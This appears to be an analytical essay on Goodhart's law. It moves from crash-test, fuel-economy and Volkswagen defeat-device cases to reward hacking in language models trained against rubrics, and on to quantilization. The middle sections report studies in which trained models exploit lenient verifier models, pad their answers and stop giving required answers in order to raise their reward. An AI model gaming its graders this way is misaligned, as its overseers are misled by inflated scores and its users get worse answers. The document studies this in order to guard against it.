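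Ratings are linked to driver deaths as well as to the behaviour of crash-test dummies. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash from 2012 to 2020. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 per cent for cars rated acceptable and 5 per cent for those rated marginal, although the last figure was not statistically significant in the underlying study, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved, but they couldn't rule out that safer drivers choose better-rated cars in ways these adjustments miss.

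The 12 per cent probably understates the benefit in small overlap crashes, which the test imitates, because federal records don't identify them and the study had to include all frontal crashes. In 2012 IIHS attributed about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars to small overlaps. If that quarter also holds for deaths in poorly rated cars, and the whole improvement came from small overlap crashes, the risk of death in those crashes was roughly half as high in cars with good ratings as in cars with poor ones. That is a large gain from a voluntary rating. About 10 per cent of cars earned a good rating when the programme began, and by 2023 virtually all did, on both the driver and passenger sides.

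### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union has set limits since 2009 on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. A car's carbon dioxide is proportional to the fuel it burns, so drivers' fuel records provide an independent check. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared the two since 2012. The gap is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official value:

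| Year of registration | Test | ICCT average of many sources | Drivers' logs on Spritmonitor.de | On-board fuel meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 8–9% | 4% | – |
| 2014 | Old | 38% | – | – |
| 2016 | Old | 42% | 37% | – |
| 2017 | Old | 39% | – | – |
| 2018 | New | – | 8% | – |
| 2021 | New | – | 11–12% | 18% |
| 2022 | New | – | 11–12% | 18% |
| 2023 | New | – | 11–12% | 19% |

The figures in the last two columns come from *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026). The ICCT averages come from successive editions of one series, as given in the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT: From Laboratory to Road – 2015 update*, Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures* and ICCT's *From laboratory to road*. In the edition covering 2017, ICCT describes the gap as stable, which implies that it had lowered its earlier figure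 for 2016. Only changes within a column mean much, because Spritmonitor is a German website used mostly by private drivers, while the ICCT average and the meters also cover company cars.

The gap between official and real-world fuel economy widened as regulators tightened the limits. According to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising*, official emissions improved by 1 per cent a year before 2008 and 3 per cent a year afterwards. The gap also grew in the United States, China and Japan, but ICCT (2017) found that it grew fastest in the EU. The old rules gave carmakers considerable freedom in preparing a car for its test. Some of the growth happened without manipulation, since a system that stops the engine at red lights saves more fuel on a test with long periods of idling than on a motorway.

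S still carried some information about G. Official emissions fell 30 per cent between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Road emissions were 9 per cent above the official figure in 2001 and 39 per cent above it in 2017, so they fell only 11 per cent, from about 185 to about 165 grams. Each gram saved in the laboratory therefore corresponded to a saving of about 0.4 grams on the road. Between 2012 and 2016, laboratory emissions fell by nearly 11 per cent and road emissions by only 2 per cent, so the standard was probably getting close to its turning point. The car market was also changing, so these trends can't isolate the effect of the test.

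The new test, called the WLTP, became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. Spritmonitor's gap fell from 37 per cent for 2016 cars to about 8 per cent for 2018 cars, then began to grow again. An earlier ICCT study put it at 14 per cent for 2022, slightly above the revised figure in the table.

Since 2021 new cars have had to carry meters that record fuel use and distance. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported the European Commission's first results, for cars registered that year. The gap between official and real-life emissions was 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel. Díaz and colleagues had more data and weighted models by sales, which gave a gap of 18 per cent for 2021 and 19 per cent for 2023. Without the weighting, the 2023 figure would be about 23 per cent. The 2023 records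 cover only 13 per cent of that year's cars with combustion engines. The latest official dataset, which the European Environment Agency (2026) published on 3 September 2026, covers 9.9 million cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024.

The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on a rechargeable battery or on fuel. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value on the road. Díaz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the share of electric driving that regulators assume when they calculate the official value. A maker can earn a low official figure by fitting a large battery, even if the owner seldom charges it. This is causal Goodhart without cheating, because the battery raises S but only charging it reduces emissions. Excluding fully electric cars, official emissions of new cars fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while estimated road emissions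 fell by 1 per cent.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

A defeat device is a part or program that weakens a car's pollution controls outside emissions tests. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing one in about 482,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015. The software detected a laboratory test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later put the number of affected cars at about 11 million worldwide.

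This was the clearest of the three cases, an example of adversarial Goodhart through metric manipulation. It concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, so it does not explain the gap in fuel use. Unlike the other cases, it did not depend on a missing clause, since US and European law already banned defeat devices. The weak point was the verifier, which tested cars only under conditions that a computer could recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for ICCT, found the excess emissions in 2014 by measuring them with portable equipment on ordinary roads. Europe began to require this kind of test for new models in September 2017.

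### How long revision took

The start date of each exploitation is uncertain, so the delays below are estimates. For the bridges, "revision" means the new Tacoma Narrows Bridge, because there was no single code to amend.

| Case | Mode of Goodhart's law | First exploitation | First clear evidence | Revision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slender bridge decks | Extremal | Late 1930s | Collapse, 1940 | New bridge, 1950 | About 12 years |
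| One-sided strengthening | Causal, arguably adversarial | 2012–2014 | IIHS tests, 2016 | Passenger-side ratings, 2017 | 3–5 years |
| Fuel use under the old test | Causal and adversarial, in unknown shares | 2001–2009 | ICCT studies, from 2012 | New test, 2017–2018 | 8–17 years |
| Volkswagen's software | Adversarial | About 2008 | Road tests, 2014 | Compulsory road tests, 2017 | About 9 years |
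| Plug-in hybrids under the new test | Causal | 2017–2018 | Usage studies, from 2020 | New assumption due in 2027 | About 10 years |

Bridge engineers diagnosed the problem much faster than they revised their standards. The federal board reported within five months of the collapse. The University of Washington Libraries' *United States Public Roads Administration Advisory Board* describes a group set up in 1942 that then coordinated research for years. The replacement bridge has trusses 33 feet deep, about four times the depth of the girders that failed, and open grates in the roadway to let the wind through. The US government now requires wind-tunnel tests of a model for any bridge built with federal money.

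IIHS acted fastest, probably because it runs its own tests and gives its own awards. It could add a requirement without new legislation. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that IIHS made a good or acceptable passenger-side result a condition of its top award from the 2018 model year. Makers had little time to respond, but The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars in the first official round had a structure rated poor or marginal. Some makers may have begun to change their designs after the 2016 study, or these models may never have had the weakness.

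In every case except the bridges, the evidence came from someone who measured closer to G than the standard did. The European Union is making such measurement routine. Its law requires the Commission to publish a method by 2026 for correcting each maker's targets when its road gap grows, and Díaz and colleagues suggest applying it from 2027. A maker whose cars drifted further from their official values would then face a stricter limit, so it would gain less from the test however it had produced the gap. This works only because the meters record fuel use, which is easy to count. No comparable meter measures a bridge's resistance to twisting before it is exposed to wind.

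### Firms and trained systems

Carmakers optimize slowly. The 97 redesigns that IIHS counted took 13 companies about four years, or roughly two a month. Training can update a neural network's policy thousands of times in an afternoon. Carmakers' trials are also expensive, because each crash test destroys a car. Even a company that simulates most crashes must eventually build a real car. Müller and colleagues could test each of their simulated ships on 10,000 encounters. The histories therefore come from optimizers that made few attempts, and a trained system would find many exploits that no firm has had time to look for.

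Liability and the risk to reputation restrain firms and engineers in ways that a standard does not capture. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States over its defeat devices, software that cheated emissions tests, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Leon Moisseiff never designed another bridge after his Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940. Companies also need employees to carry out a fraud, and any of them may object or tell someone. A trained policy has no money or reputation to lose, and a penalty affects its behaviour only if the penalty enters the reward. Training can produce the equivalent of a defeat device without anyone deciding to build one. The developer or operator can be sued, but may not know that the policy has found an exploit.

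Once someone discovers a problem, a policy is faster to correct than a car or a bridge. Volkswagen had to recall or buy back cars already on the road, and Washington State waited ten years for its new bridge. A developer can replace the policy on every ship in a fleet with an earlier version within hours.

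## Training on written criteria

If the criteria used to train a policy leave something out, whether the policy does it depends on chance or on how it behaved before training. Even a complete list of criteria can fail if the verifier gives credit for things the policy didn't do. Recent experiments with language models provide evidence on both problems, although nearly all of them use criteria that are newer and cruder than a safety code.

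### What the criteria leave out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) treat omission as a problem of shared resources. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. The attributes draw on a limited resource, so once it runs out, raising one attribute means lowering another. The reward covers only some attributes and rises with each of those. Every attribute has a minimum value.

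Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the reward leaves out is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute the reward covers, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

For a ship, the shared resource might be time and sea room. Suppose that a standard scores how early a ship turns and how widely it passes other vessels, while its owners also care about its distance from shoals and its punctuality. Let G be the sum of all four attributes and S the sum of the two scored ones. For the limit on resources, borrow a rule that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in an example about recommending content, in which the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. With floors at zero and an invented starting point, training takes the ship through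 these states:

| Each scored attribute | Each unscored attribute | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The turning point comes at S = 10. Gaining the last 1 per cent of the score lowers G by almost two points, far more than any other 1 per cent does.

A real ship meets only some of the theorem's conditions. Owners care about things that no clause mentions, and a wide detour uses up time and sea room. But not everything owners care about competes for those resources. Switching off the navigation lights wouldn't help a ship turn earlier, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a trained ship to do it. The theorem also requires the score to keep rising with each scored attribute, which is true of a margin or an open-ended count but not of a pass-or-fail check. Finally,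 it requires the optimizer to reach the highest score. In the table, G falls back to its starting value only when S reaches 99 per cent of its maximum.

Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger second theorem, fully optimizing any incomplete reward can push utility below any chosen level. The theorem requires at least one unmentioned attribute to have a low enough floor. It also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction always ends in a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects to both requirements. A high floor can prevent the harm. If coastguards kept the ship's two unscored attributes at 3 or above, for instance, training would end with G at 18.8, better than where it began. The other requirement excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, and Neth points out that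 optimizing a proxy can do harm in those cases too. For example, the second theorem does not strictly apply to the ship, because losing the vessel and everyone aboard is a finite loss, but it is still a severe one.

The model also suggests why a good code can go out of date during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. At the start of the example, the two scored attributes are seven times as sensitive as the other two, so the drafters chose well. Accident inquiries probably tend to find such attributes, because accidents happen where crews have neglected something important. By S = 10 all four attributes are equally sensitive. After that, the two unscored attributes are more sensitive, but the standard still rewards only the scored ones.

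One remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in S is also a gain in G. But the designer would need a way to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The other remedy is to keep revising the criteria to cover whichever attributes are currently most sensitive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantees improvement if the optimizer moves slowly between revisions and lowers unscored attributes only when doing so lets it raise scored ones. Without the assumption about unscored attributes, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the system off immediately.

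### Experiments with omitted goals

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. It had no term for giving the right answer, or any answer, although the prompt told the model to finish with a line giving its answer.

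On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0 per cent, no better than guessing, to 7.2 per cent. The share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent, which accounts for the whole decline. The average response grew from 107 words to 193 and had about ten times as many citations.

Responses could not exceed 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, and in the second half of training they averaged about 250. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit, and the answer was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk therefore can't tell whether the model learned not to give an answer or reached the limit before it could give one. They offer a proof that giving no answer is optimal under such a reward, but the proof doesn't resolve this. Without a length limit, adding an answer to a long response would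 not lower the reward and might raise it slightly because of the extra words.

Either way, the result fits the resource model closely. The scored content and the unscored answer drew on the same tokens, and the trained model almost stopped giving answers. When it did answer, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, but that figure is based on about 35 responses. In a smaller test, it answered only five questions and got one right. The study used one model and one training run, and no profession would adopt a standard like this one.

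Its results also suggest that an omission can be hard to repair. A bare correct answer would have earned about −1.1, while the trained model's responses averaged about 1.0. According to Sahoo and Shenk, a bonus for correctness would have to exceed roughly 2 for such an answer to compete.

There is less evidence on traffic and collision rules. Pan and colleagues' simulated cars waited on the ramp because they were rewarded for average speed, a proxy the researchers chose rather than a traffic rule. Müller and colleagues did train ships on codified collision rules, but the researchers' own reward terms guided the ships where no rule applied. One of those terms rewarded arrival, so when the more compliant ships reached their goals less often, the trade-off was between two scored attributes. A direct test would train ships on the rules and one commercial objective, such as saving fuel, and then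 measure something neither covers, such as clearance from small boats that don't broadcast their position.

### Passing with nothing to spare

Many companies treat a standard as a condition to satisfy while they pursue something else, such as speed or profit. If extra compliance slows a ship down, an optimizer that maximizes speed subject to the standard will produce a ship that only just meets it.

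Suppose the standard requires each of the two scored attributes in the earlier example to reach 5, and the company rewards punctuality. The ship keeps both at 5, lets its distance from the shoals fall to zero and puts its remaining resources into punctuality, which rises to 7.07. It passes every check, but G is 17.1 instead of the 20 the same resources could have produced. Raising the threshold barely helps, because the ship still keeps no distance from the shoals. The best threshold, about 5.8, gives a G of 17.3. A new clause requiring a distance of 5 would bring G back to 20.

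A more precise optimizer also leaves a smaller margin above the required minimum. Suppose a crew is following the rule that requires a turn of at least 20 degrees, and its turns vary around the intended angle with a standard deviation of 8 degrees. To fail only once in a hundred encounters, the crew must aim for nearly 39 degrees. An autopilot with a standard deviation of half a degree can achieve the same pass rate by aiming for about 21. If drafters had found the 20-degree rule adequate by watching human crews, the good results would have come from turns almost twice as wide as the rule required. The crews would have left that margin to allow for their own error, and the drafters would not have thought to write it into the rule.

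In practice, the minimum is whatever the verifier accepts, which may be less than the clause requires. The gap is small when the verifier is a program that measures angles, but it can be large when the verifier is a language model that grades answers against a written criterion.

### When the verifier is too lenient

The most detailed study of this problem, from Scale AI, is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained language models on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a verifier model marked as met. The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each domain, they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

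Three more capable models that took no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected.

| Domain | Verifier | Agreement with panel on the untrained model's answers | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
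|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak medical verifier agreed with the panel on more than 80% of criteria before training, but by the end of training nearly two-thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved. Its agreement with the panel on ordinary answers poorly predicted how it would perform under optimization pressure.

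Part of the increase may come from the verifier's random errors, which account for a larger share of new credits as the policy's real improvement slows. But the panel's own score levelled off while the training score kept rising, so the evidence for divergence does not depend on this one measure.

Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, followed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, the score rose from the untrained model's 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, still well above where it started. The decline erased about a fifth of the gain, although the paper's text gives the figure as 25 per cent. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to it.

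When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the panel's scores were higher, but the share of rejected credit again started near 39 per cent and climbed by about 25 points.

Of 53,447 undeserved credits, 36 per cent went to answers that met only some parts of a criterion. In another 35 per cent, the verifier inferred something the answer did not state. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

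In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested leniency more directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet one criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. In one example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent, and the criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines vary between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. To remedy this, Fan and Yoon score separately whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, then use the lowest score.

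The leniency that remains with a strong verifier is harder to estimate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per domain. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. The strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel's range, so some of the 15 to 28 per cent of credits that the panel rejected may have been the panel's own mistakes. The weak verifier scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, so the evidence against it is stronger.

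### Hiding criteria at random

A strong verifier is expensive, so some developers try to make a weak one harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every training step. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them is still fair. Tests use the full rubric.

Suppose that two answers each beat the average for their prompt by 10 points. One is a point better on ten criteria, and the other is 10 points better on a single criterion. If each criterion has an even chance of being hidden, both answers keep an expected lead of 5 points. But the broadly better answer's lead has a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, while the other's lead is either 10 or nothing. In general, if each criterion has a probability f of being hidden, the lead has mean and variance

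mean = (1 − f) · Σ a, variance = f(1 − f) · Σ a²,

where a is the weighted lead on one criterion. The method makes the reward for a narrow shortcut less reliable without making it smaller on average. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established it as the mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers on prompts from other benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's score climbed to 72 per cent. The averages between steps 400 and 600 were:

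| Share of criteria hidden | Medical: stronger judge's score | Medical: criteria wrongly credited | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: criteria wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were hidden and 16.4 points when half were. Hiding 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none. Another method, giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, also did worse than no change. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrated the pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

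The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Most settings had only one run, but the 4-billion-parameter model had two medical runs with half the criteria hidden. One averaged 26.2 per cent and the other 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. A refinement that hides similar criteria together beat ordinary dropout by 2.8 points in one pair of runs with this model and lost by 1.1 in the other. The largest model's 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

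For a ship, a designer would probably not want to drop the collision term from half the training steps. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout but have not tried it. Dropout also cannot help with anything the criteria don't cover, since it only hides existing criteria.

### When the criteria are incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues also had judges compare answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing the rubric. They tested the medical policy trained with the strong verifier, whose credits the panel mostly accepted. The three judge models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

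The judges without the rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts:

| Quality | Medical test prompts: untrained | Medical test prompts: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
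| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90 per cent of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 per cent was on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for the second. Answers almost tripled in length. The policy met criteria for safety disclaimers more than twice as often, yet the judges rated its answers slightly less safe.

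This resembles the omission model, with the reader's attention as the shared resource. Conciseness received almost no reward and fell the most. But the unscored qualities were still well above their floors when training stopped, and the evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Nobody has yet retrained the model on a rubric with more weight on errors to see whether the decline disappears.

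The size of the decline depends partly on how the judges were told to grade. They had no rubric, but their written instructions defined factual correctness by the number of false claims. An answer three times as long will usually contain more false claims even if each claim is just as likely to be true. In Mahmoud and colleagues' own analysis, the number of incorrect claims rose as answers met more of the criteria that reward content, but the error rate did not rise. The instructions also told judges to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. That preference is sensible for medical advice, but it is another written standard, and no patients or doctors took part in the comparison.

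A better verifier does far more to correct lenient grading than to make up for gaps in the rubric, and even a perfect one would still have rewarded every disclaimer. Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in the medical runs and from 1.65 to 0.31 in the science runs. Even in science, judges without the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier to the untrained model on only 37.6 per cent of prompts.

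Gaps in a rubric are best filled before training, which can exploit them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model searches for gaps by writing bad answers that meet every criterion. In a simple example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so it passes an answer that also places Paris in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. Averaged over nine test sets, scoring with the finished rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. Policies trained on these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

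A shipping company could do the same with a safety code by paying experienced captains to devise manoeuvres that satisfy every clause but no good seaman would make. But the method finds only faults that the person judging can recognise, and a captain may be no better than anyone else at judging a manoeuvre that nobody has tried.

### From rubrics for one prompt to a professional code

In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, models generated the training rubrics separately for each prompt, and no profession had revised them after seeing them fail. A code written after accidents is likely to contain more prohibitions, because investigators look for what somebody did wrong, and this may protect it from the imbalance that produced long, padded answers. But its prohibitions cover the mistakes of human crews, and a trained policy may make different ones.

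A code such as the COLREGs also applies the same clauses to every voyage. In their work on dropout, Yang and colleagues point out that general criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a shortcut that satisfies one of them earns reward on all those prompts. Similarly, a loophole in the crossing rule would earn reward in every crossing, and training would find and reinforce it sooner than a gap in a rubric for a single question. This generality also makes the code easier to repair, since one amendment closes the loophole everywhere.

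The policies in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters and gained credit mainly by writing longer answers and following templates. More capable systems might find subtler ways to exploit a verifier, or they might actually meet more of the criteria. The experiments with larger policies suggest that size alone does not remove the problem, but they covered only one domain and one weak verifier.

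How a designer scores a clause also affects which fault is likely. A language model judging whether a turn was early and substantial may accept a small, late one. A program that measures the turn's angle and timing will rarely be too lenient, but it checks only those two numbers.

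## Quantilization against a standard

Drafters can close gaps in a standard and developers can pay for stricter verifiers, but only after somebody has noticed a fault. Limiting how common any behaviour can become, relative to baseline practice, also gives some protection against unnoticed faults. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that does this in a 2016 workshop paper, announced in MIRI's *New paper*. Her quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of baseline behaviour, ranked by S, instead of taking the best option. With q = 0.1, a shipping company choosing from a thousand recorded crossings would copy a random one of the hundred highest-scoring instead of the single highest.

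### The bound and its proof

Suppose crews choose a behaviour x with probability b(x), and the quantilizer chooses it with probability Q(x). Q(x) is b(x)/q if x ranks above the cut-off and 0 if it ranks below. A behaviour exactly at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is at most b(x)/q. So Q(x) ≤ b(x)/q for every behaviour.

Now let H(x) be any kind of harm, measured so that it is never negative. Then

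E_Q[H] = Σ Q(x)·H(x) ≤ Σ [b(x)/q]·H(x) = E_b[H]/q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm that the crews cause, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. The proof does not use S, so the bound holds however badly the drafters wrote the standard, and it covers harms that nobody thought to list. It also holds however the designer breaks ties between manoeuvres with the same score, even if by preferring the one that saves fuel. In the worst case, the top fraction contains all the harm in baseline practice, and the quantilizer causes exactly 1/q times the crews' expected harm.

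Quantilization is also optimal in the limited sense that no policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected S, although some may have a higher expected G. If a policy makes one manoeuvre more than 1/q times as common as it is among crews, it breaks the bound when that manoeuvre is the only harmful one. A policy that satisfies the bound for every possible harm must therefore keep the probability of each behaviour x at or below b(x)/q. To maximize expected S under those limits, a policy must raise the best-scoring behaviour to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what the quantilizer does.

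### Three answers under a quantilizer

In Gans's example of good, mediocre and flashy answers, the flashy answer had the highest score and the lowest true value. The effect of a quantilizer on that example is a matter of arithmetic:

| q | Bits of selection | Good | Mediocre | Flashy | E[G] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
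| 0.064 | 4.0 | 69% | 0% | 31% | 0.743 |
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Expected true value peaks at q = 0.51, where the last mediocre answer drops out, and falls below the baseline once q is under about 0.064. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer is 2.3 nats from baseline practice. The optimizer that weights answers by exp(λS) is the same distance away at λ = 200, but its expected true value is only 0.555. It makes the flashy answer about 34 times as common as in baseline practice, compared with ten times for the quantilizer.

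Even so, keeping only the best of sixteen answers cancels the whole benefit. A developer who knows only that the bound holds can't tell whether q = 0.1 is cautious or reckless, because that depends on how common harm is in baseline practice. A safety code's incident record can help estimate that rate.

### Setting q from an incident record

Suppose the company wants the chance of sinking another vessel to stay below a limit h per crossing, and its record of N independent crossings contains no sinking. If the true rate were r, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − r)^N, or about exp(−rN). This falls to 5 per cent when rN is 3, so the company can put the rate at no more than 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. A quantilizer multiplies the rate by at most 1/q. To keep it within the limit, the company needs

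q ≥ 3/(N·h).

| Crossings without a sinking | Limit per crossing | Smallest q | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 5.1 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 | 8.4 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | None | – |

In the last row, q would have to be 3, which is impossible. A million clean crossings aren't enough to show that the crews themselves meet a limit of one in a million, so they can't justify any optimization beyond what the crews already do. Each additional bit of selection requires a record twice as long. Aouad and colleagues found a similar logarithmic relation between the amount of training data and the useful gain from optimization.

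The same calculation works when the record includes sinkings. If there were ten in the million crossings (N), the 95 per cent upper limit on the sinking rate rises from 3/N to about 17/N. To keep the rate under quantilization at or below one in 10,000, q must then be at least 0.17, which allows about 2.6 bits of optimization.

The bound also covers dangers the company doesn't know about because its record is too short to reveal them. In a million crossings, a quantilizer with q = 0.03 would use the earlier one-in-ten-million manoeuvre at most about three times, with an expected 0.3 accidents, compared with 10,000 for the trained ship.

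All this assumes that the recorded crossings are representative. If the company recorded only summer voyages, the calculation does not apply to an autopilot that sails in winter. A million crossings under the same ten masters also provide less information than a million independent ones.

Harm also has to be visible in the record. Suppose only one sinking in five is recorded, perhaps because small fishing boats sink at night with no witnesses. A clean record of a million crossings then puts an upper bound of 15 per million on the true rate, and the smallest q rises from 0.03 to 0.15.

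The proof also assumes that the harm from each manoeuvre stays fixed. But a manoeuvre that is safe when one ship in a thousand makes it may become dangerous when a whole fleet does, and other masters may change their habits once they learn how the autopilots behave.

Finally, the autopilot must sample from what crews do, but in practice a developer would train a network to imitate the crews and sample from the network. The network might make a dangerous mistake that no crew has ever made, say once in 10,000 crossings. The crews' clean record would be no evidence about that mistake, and a quantilizer could make it 33 times as common.

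### Setting q from the measured error of the score

The incident record limits one harm at a time. A company that can measure G on a sample of ordinary crossings could instead set q from the average amount k by which S overstates G, counting understatements as zero. This overstatement is never negative, so the bound applies to it:

E_Q[G] ≥ E_Q[S] − k/q.

If S is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in baseline practice, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed value of G is 1 − q/2 − k/q. This guarantee is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k). If k is 0.02, the company should keep the top fifth, which guarantees a G of 0.8, compared with 0.48 for copying the crews. Keeping the top 2 per cent would guarantee only −0.01.

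A generalization bound supplies k. In machine learning this is an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases from the same distribution as its test cases. The company would take n crossings that played no part in designing the score, average the overstatement, and add an allowance for chance. If each error lies between 0 and 1, a standard allowance at 95 per cent confidence is 1.22/√n. With a measured average of 0.01, the results are:

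| Crossings checked | Upper limit on k | Best q | Guaranteed G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
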